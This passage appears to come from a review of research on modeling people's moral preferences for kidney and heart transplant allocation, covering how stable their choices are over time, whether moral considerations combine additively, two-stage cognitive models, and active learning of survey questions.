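Boerstler and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the changes, one of which was rushing. Slower answers were not more stable, as they should have been if people switched because they were rushing. In the second experiment, stability was 93.1% over all six pairs and 92.1% among answers that took at least nine seconds. On the hard pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for unusual answers and 9.1 seconds for usual ones.

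Patients can differ in many ways without making people's answers inconsistent. The patients in the easy pair described above differed on all five features, as did those in all three hard pairs, yet the easy pair's stability was 99%. Six pairs are too few to rule out any effect of complexity, perhaps because people lose track when there are too many differences.

The third explanation did best. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and measured the gap between the two patients' scores. On the hard pairs, people with a larger gap gave more stable answers, with a correlation of 0.43. This test is partly circular because the repeated answers also went into the model, so repeatedly switching on a pair pulls its two fitted scores together. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the weights from the other pairs only, and they also found that answers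 were less stable when the two options scored closely.

This makes a person's preferences harder to learn, because the most informative choices are the close calls, where answers are least reliable. An easy pair reveals almost nothing about how someone trades waiting time against life years, since nearly any set of weights would lead to the same choice.

Some switching may also be harmless. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims to a kidney can pick one today and the other tomorrow without changing their view. Boerstler and colleagues accept this, but point out that both patients still care who gets it.

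### Changed rules or too little data

Repeated pairs make up only a small part of each session. To use the rest, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's answers and checked how often a person's models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. The figures below are for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

| Models compared | First experiment | Second experiment |
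|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Perfectly consistent rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The middle row gives a baseline for the top row. The researchers wrote a rule that, in the second experiment, always favors the patient who has waited longer, breaks ties by the number of dependents, and so on down the list. They applied it to the pairs that each participant had seen and fitted models to the results. The rule never changes, yet its models disagreed about 11% of the time because 60 answers are too few to identify it precisely. That leaves only about nine percentage points of the 20% disagreement between a real person's sessions to explain.

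Boerstler and colleagues take this remainder as evidence that the way people decide changes from one session to the next. That is plausible, but a person could also be following a fixed rule that is harder to learn from 60 answers than the simulated one, or applying fixed weights a bit erratically.

They also found it surprising that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than with other people. The comparison probably understates this gap, because the models of different people each learned from all of a person's sessions, while the models of the same person each learned from only one.

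### A larger group

Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with more people and eight features per patient. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions and 132 completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart on average. Six repeated pairs appeared twice in every session, so people who completed at least three sessions saw each pair six to ten times.

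On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most stable when one feature favored one patient and seven favored the other, and less stable when the advantages were evenly divided. Closer decisions, weight spread over more features in the model, and slower answers were all associated with lower stability.

The true figures for the public may be worse, since two-thirds of the people who passed the checks didn't complete three sessions. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments*, a study of consumers' views on a stem cell food technology, found that people who chose to take a second survey had been more consistent in the first than those who didn't.

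Keswani and colleagues also measured model stability, which is how far models fitted to a person's answers in different sessions agree beyond chance. Suppose the models from Monday and Wednesday agree on 80% of new pairs, and would agree on 50% by chance. Their agreement is 30 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 50, so model stability is 0.6.

This number fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was −0.12, which is weak but unlikely to be an accident in a sample of this size. (One sentence in the paper calls the correlation positive, which is a slip. The minus sign is right, and the same sentence goes on to describe growing disagreement.)

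### Four kinds of respondent

The researchers then split people at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers | Models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then simplified in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
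| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and shifted the weights between them |

Most people were either more stable than the median person on both measures or less stable on both, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.65.

Keswani and colleagues interpret these patterns as different kinds of change. The 196 people in the top two rows gradually simplified how they decided. Those in the third row kept weighing many considerations and answered close cases differently from one time to the next. Those in the last row either revised what mattered to them or answered somewhat at random. People in this last group answered faster than those in the third, which suggests that they deliberated less.

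The evidence for the last mechanism is weaker than it looks. The researchers report that this group's weights shifted more and more over the sessions, but their measure adds up the changes between sessions, so it can never go down. The total is informative only in comparison with other groups. It was high in this group, but erratic answers alone would make the weights unstable even if the person's values stayed the same. Model stability is also a sum over consecutive sessions, so unless the researchers adjusted for the number of sessions, someone who completed three would tend to look less stable than someone who completed five.

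### The effect on trained models

Predictions were much worse for the people who changed their answers most. Keswani and colleagues trained neural networks on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. A neural version of the Bradley–Terry model made 16 more wrong predictions per hundred for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person wouldn't repeat.

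They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on half of everyone's answers, pooled. The difference between the same two groups shrank to 0.05. But this model made more errors than the personal models in every group, so the smaller difference is no reason to prefer it.

To see whether models go out of date, the researchers trained them on a single session and tested them on the later ones. For the least stable group, error rose significantly with the number of questions since training when the models were trained on the first, third or fourth session. The rise narrowly missed significance when they were trained on the second. Error rose less for the other groups.

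However, much of the least stable group's disadvantage was there from the start. In the study's regression, the error rate on the first questions after training was already 6–16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group. Retraining the model regularly would deal with the drift, but it wouldn't remove the inconsistency present on the first day.

### Do the changes last?

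If someone changes their mind for a reason, they should usually keep the new view for a while. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* tested this with sacrificial dilemmas (choices like the trolley problem). Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to rate six of them on a seven-point scale, then asked again about a week later. On average, 14% of ratings switched between "should" and "should not", from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Another 11% moved to or from the neutral midpoint.

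The researchers then invited everyone back for a third round, and analyzed data from 241 people. Those who had changed their verdict between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of changing it again. When asked, only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on any of them. These people accounted for less than a fifth of the changed verdicts. Scores on a test of open-minded thinking didn't predict who would change.

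So most changes over a week probably didn't result from reflection. All three checks support this conclusion, but they don't prove it. Someone whose real view is close to neutral can easily cross the midpoint twice, and people don't always know why their judgment changed.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that responses to sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as responses to two standard moral questionnaires, although the dilemmas are extreme cases and might reasonably be expected to be less stable.

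### Are other choices any steadier?

In retest studies of ordinary choices, people usually answer each question twice, and researchers count how often the two answers match. This is stricter than measuring response stability. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give two different answers about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The figure for a whole group is a little lower, because people vary in how often they change their answers and some never do. Based on the averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report, two answers to a hard pair in the second experiment would differ roughly 18–23% of the time.

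The closest non-moral comparison is *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*. Mørkbak and Olsen had 25 people in Copenhagen choose between three bags of apples in 12 scenarios, then go through the scenarios again two weeks later. One scenario, drawn at random, was real, so people paid for the apples and took them home. They made the same choice both times in 78.7% of cases.

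In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, health researchers asked people twice whether they would prefer the worst possible state of health or being dead. About 83% gave the same answer both times. The table also includes the risky choices from *Experience and rationality under risk*.

| Choice | Possible answers | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
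| Hard kidney pairs | 2 | About 77–82% |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 3, counting the midpoint | 75% |
| Bags of apples | 3 | 79% |
| Worst health or death | 2 | 83% |
| Risky choices near indifference | 2 | 71% |

These figures need to be adjusted for chance, since two random answers match more often when there are only two options. Cohen's kappa does this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.62 for the apples and 0.64 for the health question. The same calculation gives a slightly lower figure for the hard kidney pairs, roughly 0.5–0.6, but Boerstler and colleagues picked those pairs because people disagreed about them, while the apple scenarios were a mix of easy and hard.

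The pattern of changes is similar too. Mørkbak and Olsen found that people were more likely to repeat a choice when one bag was clearly better for them, and less likely when they answered slowly. Earlier studies they review show that ordinary choices also become less consistent over longer periods, with 64% matching after six months and about 60% after 11 months. Neither kidney study followed people for nearly that long.

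*Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods* (Brown, Kingsley and colleagues, 2008) compared choices about public and private goods within one experiment, which avoids the problem of comparing results across different experiments. People were only slightly less consistent about public goods than about private ones. A public good isn't the same as a moral question, but both involve benefits to other people.

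Some evidence suggests that seeing an issue as moral makes people's attitudes towards it more stable. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, ran five studies covering 19 topics, from alcohol to Barack Obama. The more people saw their attitude as moral, the better it predicted their attitude days or weeks later. In the study of alcohol, each extra point on the first attitude measurement predicted an extra 0.83 points two months later among people who saw the issue as strongly moral, and 0.67 among those who didn't.

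The effect varied by topic, and it may not hold outside surveys. In research on tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, summarized by Carnegie Mellon University, people who used moral language were generally more likely to shift their position, except when that language was about care or loyalty.

A steady attitude doesn't guarantee steady choices. Someone can be sure for years that waiting time and life expectancy both matter, and still hesitate whenever the two conflict. On present evidence, moral choices don't seem much less stable than other choices of similar difficulty. To settle the question, researchers would have to retest the same people on moral and non-moral choices, using pairs of options that each person finds equally hard to choose between.

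### Which answer should the system follow?

A change in a moral answer differs from a change in taste. If someone finds a film dull on Monday and enjoys it on Friday, both ratings can be accurate. But if they judge on Monday that only patient A should get the kidney, and on Friday that only patient B should, at least one judgment is mistaken. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this point about philosophers who use judgments of particular cases as evidence for moral theories, and it applies equally to designers who use such judgments as training data.

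Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if it comes from reflection, and arbitrary if it comes from something like fatigue. A change caused by the form of the question is also arbitrary, since few people would defend a moral view that depends on it. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports such changes in six studies with 719 people. The ranking of two actions could reverse depending on how the researchers asked for the judgment, as it does with consumer products.

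The difficulty is that different causes call for different remedies.

| Cause of the change | Answers to trust | Remedy | If the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is working out what they think | Later ones | Give recent answers more weight, or discard early ones | The model may learn shortcuts taken by a tired person |
| The person is tired or bored | Earlier ones | Ignore the later change | The model loses the person's considered view |
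| The view is fixed but the answers are noisy | All of them | Train in a way that tolerates random errors | The model blends two views into one that the person never held |
| The person has no settled view yet | None so far | Keep asking | The questions go on without the answers settling |

The choice of remedy can change the prediction a lot. Suppose the respondent in the first kidney example, whose weight on dependents dropped from 0.4 to zero, made that change after the second of five sessions. A model fitted only to the first two sessions predicts A with probability 0.77, while one fitted only to the last three predicts A with probability 0.50. A model that treats all the answers as noisy versions of a single view gives a weight of roughly 0.16 and a probability of about 0.62.

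Keswani and colleagues suggest that the 196 people who simplified their decisions may have been tired, or may have started with complicated views and worked out what really mattered to them. Both explanations would produce the same record of answers, so it is hard to pick the right remedy from choices alone.

Some evidence supports the second reading. Brown and colleagues found that people became both faster and more consistent over a series of comparisons, which they attribute to people refining vague preferences. In *Choice consistency and preference stability in test-retests of discrete choice experiment*, Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet surveyed the same people three times over two years. They found that the effect of a choice's complexity on consistency faded, which they also attribute mainly to learning. Ordinary tiredness should wear off between sessions two days apart, though boredom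 with the survey might not.

One result from the kidney study suggests the opposite. After the last session, Keswani and colleagues asked people how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the simplest models named more features than their choices reflected. If they really believed those features mattered, dropping them looks more like a shortcut than a conclusion. But the difference between groups was only just statistically significant, and people may list features because they think they ought to care about them.

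For the least stable group, noise is the more likely explanation. Their answers were hard to predict immediately after training, and the changes in answers to the sacrificial dilemmas mostly didn't last. Noise-tolerant training would be a sensible default for this group, and giving extra weight to their latest answers would mainly fit the model to noise.

Keswani and colleagues also suggest showing people where they have contradicted themselves. A survey could show both answers to a repeated pair and ask which one the person stands by, or whether the patients seem equally deserving. This would add only a few questions per person. Some people may pick an answer just to appear consistent, so a later session should repeat the pair without the reminder.

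## Modeling how people weigh moral considerations

A person who never changes an answer can still be hard to model if the model can't represent how they decide. A researcher has to choose a model class before fitting it to people's answers, and much of the work on moral preferences uses linear scores, which are weighted sums of raw feature values. Fitting then sets the weights, but it can't change the assumption that the values add up this way.

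Suppose a respondent cares whether a patient has any elderly dependents, but not how many. Having at least one is worth 0.8 points. A linear model must give each additional dependent the same number of points. If the survey compares patients with zero, one and two dependents equally often, the least-squares weight is 0.4 points per dependent, the same as in the first kidney example. The table shows the results for pairs of patients who differ only in their number of dependents.

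| Dependents | Respondent's real gap | Model's gap | Real chance of choosing the patient with more | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 69% | 60% |
| 2 against 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 against 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 50% | 60% |
| 6 against 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 69% | 92% |

The model is off by at most ten percentage points within the range the survey covered, so a test on similar patients would find little wrong with it. The error more than doubles for a patient with six dependents, a case the survey didn't include.

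### Do moral considerations add up?

A linear model assumes that points rise in a straight line as a feature's value increases, and that a feature earns the same points whatever else is true of the patient. The first assumption is fairly easy to drop by replacing the lines with curves. The second is harder to drop, and moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether to do so.

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) argued against the idea that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of each factor. He criticized arguments that compare two cases differing in a single factor. In the best-known pair, from the philosopher James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and doesn't save him. Rachels expects readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. Since the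 cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets the boy die, Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Kagan replied that this follows only if a factor that matters in any case matters in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002) sets out his argument. There can be another pair of cases, also differing only in killing and letting die, where the killing seems far worse. If one pair proves a general conclusion, so does the other, and killing is both worse and not worse than letting die. The alternative is that neither pair proves anything about killing in general, because its moral weight may depend on the circumstances.

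Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, describes a standoff between such rival pairs, in which each side has a pair that supports its view and an explanation of why the other side's intuition is mistaken. Frances Kamm disputes the verdict on Rachels's own pair. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she thinks someone could rightly kill Smith if his death would revive the boy, but could not do the same to Jones.

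Kagan also asked why the factors should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way. Suppose a kidney transplant has a 90% chance of giving patient A ten more years and a 30% chance of giving patient B twenty. Multiplying gives an expected gain of nine years for A and six for B. A weighted sum of probability and years gained would instead give B the same credit for the twenty years no matter how unlikely the transplant was to work.

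### What a defender of addition can say

Researchers can sometimes make a nonlinear rule additive by transforming each feature. For example, suppose someone ranks patients by expected years gained, which is the chance of success multiplied by the years gained if treatment succeeds. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, ranking patients by log(chance of success) + log(years gained) gives the same order.

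Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* gives an example that an additive model can't fit under any change of scale. A bomb goes off if two switches are in opposite positions. Both are up, and two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip a different one. There is reason to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. Suppose each villain scores +1 for getting through and −1 for failing, with weights w₁ and w₂, and people should panic when the weighted sum is zero or more. If both get through, there is no reason to panic, so w₁ + w₂ must be negative. If neither does, there is again no reason to panic, so −w₁ − w₂ must also be negative. A number and its opposite can't both be negative, so no weights work.

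Defenders of addition reply that the example lists the wrong reasons. They say the reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, which a single factor can represent. They can also say that the villains' success is a derivative reason, which counts only because of something more basic, and that only basic reasons need to add up. Keeling accepts that either reply could work here. In the kidney case, a designer would replace "age" and "dependents" with "young children who would lose a parent", if that is what the respondent cares about.

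Keeling's own objection uses simpler cases, some where either of two reasons is enough and others where both are needed. In Keeling's version of the additive model, where the cutoff is zero, the weights have to be equal in both kinds of case, so the sum is exactly zero when only one reason holds. If zero counts as enough, the model fails in cases that need both reasons, and if it doesn't, the model fails in cases that need only one. A statistician can avoid this problem by estimating the cutoff from the data, though Keeling argues that no plausible modification fixes the philosophical model.

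Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, defends additivity more generally by considering how people divide a situation into parts. If the parts don't overlap, an additive scale can agree almost completely with any assignment of values to whole situations. A view inspired by Kant seems to rule out addition, because it holds that happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious, so happiness has no fixed value to add. Brown answers that "virtuous" and "happy" overlap as propositions, so adding their values counts the common part twice.

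The nearest equivalent in a statistical model is an interaction term, an extra feature that applies only when two other features are both present. Suppose a virtuous person's happiness is worth 10 and their unhappiness 4, while a vicious person's happiness is worth 0 and their unhappiness 2. A sum reproduces all four values if it starts at 2, adds 2 for virtue, subtracts 2 for happiness, and adds 8 more when the person is both virtuous and happy.

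This defense succeeds, but it leaves the researcher with a practical problem. Eight yes-or-no features have 28 pairs and 255 possible combinations of one or more, each of which could need its own weight, and a typical session supplies about 60 answers. An additive model can describe almost any moral view if the list of features is long enough. With the short list that a survey uses, whether a respondent's considerations add up is an empirical question. (Kagan's argument doesn't settle it either, since people may add up considerations that they ought not to.)

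### How people say they decide

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public in the first half of 2024 to find out how people combine features. Participants imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. They first said which features of a patient should and shouldn't matter, then thought aloud about three pairs of patients.

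The researchers built each participant's first pair from two features the participant had called relevant, with one feature favoring each patient. The other two pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, where people had often changed their answers. The interviewees also split on these two pairs, with 14 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or treated a feature non-linearly in some other way. Three considered only whether someone had dependents, not how many, as in the example above. One of them said that whether a parent's death leaves behind one child or two, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Some participants counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, which may be partly because the interviewers had mentioned that people on dialysis live that long on average.

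Many participants also used heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the information. These were the main ones:

| Heuristic | How it works | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping small differences | Treat the patients as equal on a feature if they are close | Ignoring a two-year difference in waiting time |
| Using the most prominent feature | Let one important feature decide | Choosing the patient who would gain 20 years over the one who would gain 10 |
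| Counting favorable features | Give a patient a point for each advantage | Three points for A's dependents, life years and weight, against two for B's work hours and wait |

People combined these rules. The participant who counted three points against two added that dependents and life years deserved more weight. Others first dropped several features and then decided based on the most important one left.

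Some participants made one feature's importance depend on another. Two said a patient's children should count only if the children were young, or if the patient was young, which suggested to them that the children were too. Another gave waiting time more weight in the last pair because the two patients were more alike in other respects.

Keswani and colleagues treat all of these findings as evidence against linear models, but the findings challenge different assumptions. If the number of dependents matters only past a threshold, its effect isn't a straight line, but a model can still add 0.8 points for having any dependents. A rule that counts children only when the patient is young can't be captured by adding separate scores for age and children, so the model would need a feature for that combination.

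The interviews also offer some evidence that people use weights. Near the end, participants rated five descriptions of how they might have decided, including going with their gut and following if-then rules. Most said that giving each feature a priority weight, then adding or comparing the weights, came closest. When the interviewers asked what the weights were, participants could only say which features mattered more. Keswani and colleagues put limited trust in these ratings because many people seemed to confuse how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

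Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about a feature while explaining their choices. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then found it relevant as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their decision. A model fitted to their choices wouldn't capture these changes and doubts, though an interviewer can also prompt second thoughts that a survey wouldn't.

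These counts show that the heuristics exist, but a sample of twenty people is too small to establish how common they are. A person's explanation also doesn't prove what caused the decision, since someone may choose by instinct and then look for a respectable reason. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and three comparisons per person were too few to test whether the stated rules would predict further choices.

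### Edit each feature, then combine

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a class of models that can represent many of these rules. In these models, people first simplify or transform each feature, then combine the results to choose a patient.

The first stage applies an editing rule to each feature, which converts the raw value into the number the respondent effectively uses. A rule can turn "three dependents" into "some dependents", set an irrelevant feature to zero, make each extra year of life count for less than the one before, or leave the value unchanged. The method learns these rules from the respondent's choices, so the researcher doesn't have to guess who uses a threshold or where it lies.

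An editing rule may depend on some of the patient's other features, which Cousins and colleagues call the context. If age is the context, the model can give points for dependents when the patient is young but not when the patient is old.

The second stage is a dominance test, which compares the edited features and picks a patient. It could count each patient's advantages, rely on the most prominent feature, or apply the Bradley–Terry model to the total scores.

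Cousins and colleagues then show that this structure follows from five axioms about the probability of choosing one patient over another.

| Axiom | In plain words | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | Showing the patients in the opposite order doesn't change who gets the kidney | The chances of choosing A and choosing B sum to one |
| Weak transitivity | The chance of A over B and of B over C are enough to work out the chance of A over C | Comparisons fit together |
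| Codomain span | For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some other patient would produce that probability | Together with the two axioms above, a single score for each patient |
| Noninteractive compositionality | The separate effects of changing two features are enough to work out the effect of changing both | The score becomes a sum, with one editing rule per feature |
| Conditionally interactive compositionality | The same holds for all features outside the context | The editing rules can change with the context |

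Complementarity alone is a weak constraint. Any set of choices that satisfies it can be written as a function of the difference between two numbers, even if the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Weak transitivity and codomain span rule out such cycles. In the Bradley–Terry version, if A is chosen over B with probability 0.77 and B over C with the same probability, the score gaps of 1.2 add up to 2.4, so A is chosen over C with probability 0.92.

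With noninteractive compositionality as well, the model becomes

P(A chosen over B) = σ( [h₁(A₁) + … + h_d(A_d)] − [h₁(B₁) + … + h_d(B_d)] )

Here A₁ is patient A's value on the first of d features, and h₁ is the editing rule for that feature. The S-shaped curve σ turns the difference between the two totals into a probability. The conditional version has the same form, but each rule h can vary with the patient's own context features.

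The formula includes familiar models as special cases. For example, it becomes the linear Bradley–Terry model if σ is the logistic curve and every editing rule is a straight line through zero. Cousins and colleagues show that σ must be logistic if the model is to cover three or more options and adding an option never changes the others' relative chances of being chosen. In their experiments, they required each editing rule to be monotonic, meaning it may rise or fall but not both.

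They regard the axioms of complementarity, weak transitivity and codomain span as descriptions of good decision-making, and expect the compositionality axioms to hold for only some people. Codomain span can't be literally true of their kidney data, because each feature takes only three to five values, so there are finitely many possible patients and finitely many probabilities. The formula is a reasonable structure to try, but the axioms don't prove that it describes these respondents.

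### Rules that no single score can follow

The formula covers thresholds, diminishing returns and dependence on context, but it can't exactly reproduce two of the heuristics from the interviews. For example, someone might ignore differences in waiting time of two years or less. They would treat one year and three years as equal, and three and five as equal, but five as longer than one. No editing rule can do this, because it would have to give all three waiting times the same points and also give five years more than one. Keswani and colleagues list seven participants who ignored small differences in some feature.

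Counting favorable features causes a different problem, as three invented patients show.

| Patient | Life years gained | Years waiting | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Patient A beats patient B on life years and waiting time, B beats patient C on life years and dependents, and C beats A on waiting time and dependents. Someone who simply counts advantages therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No assignment of scores to patients can produce this cycle.

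Cousins and colleagues exclude circular preferences because their axioms describe how a person would ideally decide. They acknowledge that real people sometimes break the axioms, so a designer has to choose between modeling what people do and modeling a more consistent version of it. Someone whose choices among three patients form a circle might well withdraw one of those choices if shown all three patients together. A single score per patient also leaves out priorities about the decision rule as a whole.

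### A decision-maker who awards points

To test whether the method could recover a known process, Cousins and colleagues simulated five decision-makers based on rules from the interviews. Each one answered 1,000 questions about patients with four features. The simplest to follow awards points like this:

- one point to whichever patient would gain more life years
- one point to each patient who has any dependents
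- one point to each patient who has waited more than six years

The simulation then adds noise, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, to the difference in points and chooses A if the result is above zero. The remaining feature, past crimes, does not affect the choice. Here is an invented pair.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
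| Life years gained | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Dependents | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 2 | 2 |

The patients tie, so each has a 50% chance. If B had waited six years instead of seven, B would lose a point and A's chance would rise to 84%. If B had waited only five, nothing more would change. A linear model can't represent that pattern, because it subtracts the same number of points for each year less of waiting.

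The two-stage model learned both thresholds. Its curve for dependents jumps between zero and one, and its curve for waiting time rises after six years. Cousins and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression and a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and neither showed these rules as clearly. The two-stage model still doesn't match the rules perfectly, because the point for life years depends only on which patient has more. A lead of one year is worth as much as a lead of twenty, and no editing rule can give both leads the same value.

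On new questions, the two-stage model predicted 76% of this decision-maker's choices, compared with 74% for logistic regression and 68% for the decision tree. The noise in the choices keeps all these figures well below 100%. Even someone who knew the rule would predict ties no better than chance, and would be right 84% of the time when the patients were one point apart.

Another simulated decision-maker counts the features that favor each patient. It was the only one of the five for which the two-stage model didn't beat both logistic regression and a neural network. That fits the problem with circles, though Cousins and colleagues don't explain the result.

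### How well it predicts real people

The tests on real people used the answers that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. Cousins and colleagues removed the repeated pairs and fitted a separate model to each of 55 people, 15 from the first experiment and 40 from the second. On average, each person gave more than 300 answers. They fitted each model to a random 70% of the person's answers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times.

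| Model | First experiment | Second experiment | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Bradley–Terry with a neural network for the score | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Additive model with flexible curves | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

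The logistic regression in the table is the linear Bradley–Terry model from the first kidney example, because Cousins and colleagues fitted it to the differences between the patients. The two-stage model matched its accuracy in the first experiment and got one more prediction per hundred right in the second. The standard deviations were 0.05 to 0.06, so that difference isn't evidence of a useful gain in accuracy. A second version of the two-stage model, trained with a different measure of error, scored 0.90 and 0.89, the same as logistic regression.

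The improvement is clear only for the simulated people, whom the researchers designed to use heuristics. Real respondents may use fewer heuristics, or the survey may have made them hard to detect. Most features had only three possible values, so a curve could not differ much from a straight line. People also contradict themselves, so some of the remaining 10% of errors probably can't be removed.

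The additive model with flexible curves can also represent thresholds, but it did worse than logistic regression in both experiments, perhaps because it fitted noise. The two-stage model avoids some of this overfitting by making every curve monotonic. It also limits how much the curves differ between contexts, and when fitted to real people, it used at most one context feature per person.

What the two-stage model mainly offers is a more detailed description of how someone might be deciding. For one participant in the first experiment, it suggested that:

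- dependents and alcoholic drinks mattered most, and past crimes hardly at all
- having one dependent instead of none made a big difference, but having two instead of one made little
- extra decades of life counted only if the patient had no dependents

The logistic regression for this person showed only which features were important. The decision tree captured the importance of dependents, the threshold and the link with life expectancy, but not how little past crimes mattered. The two-stage model was 78% accurate, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for the tree.

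### Does the process matter if the answers match?

If two models would choose the same patient in every possible case, it makes no difference to patients which one a hospital uses. Cousins and colleagues accept that prediction may be enough for a recommender system, but argue that medicine and criminal sentencing are different because people expect a justification as well as an answer.

Two models can be about equally accurate and still give different answers. If one is right on 90% of pairs of patients and the other on 89%, they could disagree on as few as 1% of pairs or as many as 21%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Average accuracy on past questions is also a poor guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar patients. In the example at the start of this section, the linear model looked adequate until it was applied to someone with six dependents.

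A model that mirrors the respondent's process is also easier for the respondent to check. Because there is no independent way to verify the answers, the respondent is the best available judge of the model's rules. They can look at a curve that goes flat after one dependent and say whether that is what they meant. They can tell little from the thousands of weights in a neural network. Software can generate explanations of the network afterwards, but Keswani and colleagues point out that the network still processes information differently from a person.

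The interviewees' views on AI support both sides. Thirteen of the 20 thought that it could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might rank priorities differently. Others feared errors, bias against marginalized groups or a loss of empathy. But some hoped that AI would be more objective than they were, including three who suspected that they were biased on certain features, for example because they were parents themselves. A faithful copy of their process would preserve the very thing they wanted to remove. (The participants were younger than 54 and mostly liberal on social issues, so the public as a whole may feel differently.)

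Heuristics raise the same difficulty. People use them partly to save effort, which a computer doesn't need to do. If a respondent ignores waiting time because comparing six features is tiring, a system that copies this will be worse by the respondent's own standards. But the participant who refused to distinguish between one bereaved child and two was giving a moral reason. Both kinds of respondent could produce a flat curve, and their choices wouldn't show why.

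It is also unclear whether the two-stage model captures how real people decide. In the simulations, the researchers could compare the learned rules with the true ones, but nobody asked the participant with the interest in dependents and drinks whether the description was accurate. Different processes can lead to the same choices, as strict priorities and very unequal weights sometimes do. Cousins and colleagues say user studies still need to test how well people understand and trust the models.

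For now, logistic regression is a sensible default for predicting choices between patients like those in the survey, and a study of heart transplant allocation also lends some support to linear utilities. The two-stage model is more useful for generating hypotheses about thresholds and exceptions. A researcher could fit both models to the same answers, find the pairs of patients for which they predict different choices, and show the respondent those pairs along with the rule each model implies. That would test the learned rules more directly than comparing average accuracy again.

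## Choosing the next question

Learning thresholds, exceptions and context requires people to answer questions, and they will answer only so many. In a survey about heart transplant policy by Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, 2026), participants who quit did so after about eight questions on average. A hospital surveying its own doctors can probably count on a few dozen answers from each.

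In active learning, the researcher uses the earlier answers to choose each new question, so as to learn more from each answer. Suppose the researcher needs to learn only how many years of waiting one dependent is worth to a respondent, and the value could be anything from 0 to 16. The researcher first asks the respondent to choose between a patient with one more dependent and a patient who has waited eight years longer. Either answer cuts the range in half, and three more questions chosen the same way narrow it to a single year. If the researcher picked the waiting times at random, it would take about 30 questions to do as well on average, because most of the times would fall outside the remaining range.

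Repeatedly halving the range can miss a change of mind. In the same example, if a dependent is worth three years to the respondent, the first two answers narrow the range to 0–4. If the respondent then reconsiders and decides that a dependent is worth ten years, a researcher who keeps halving will never again ask about anything above four years, but one who asks at random soon will.

### The loop and two ways to choose

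In their 2024 paper, Keswani and colleagues tested active learning with a simple loop:

1. Start with an empty list of answers.
2. Choose a pair of patients.
3. Ask the respondent which one should get the kidney.
4. Add the pair and the answer to the list.
5. Fit a model to the whole list.
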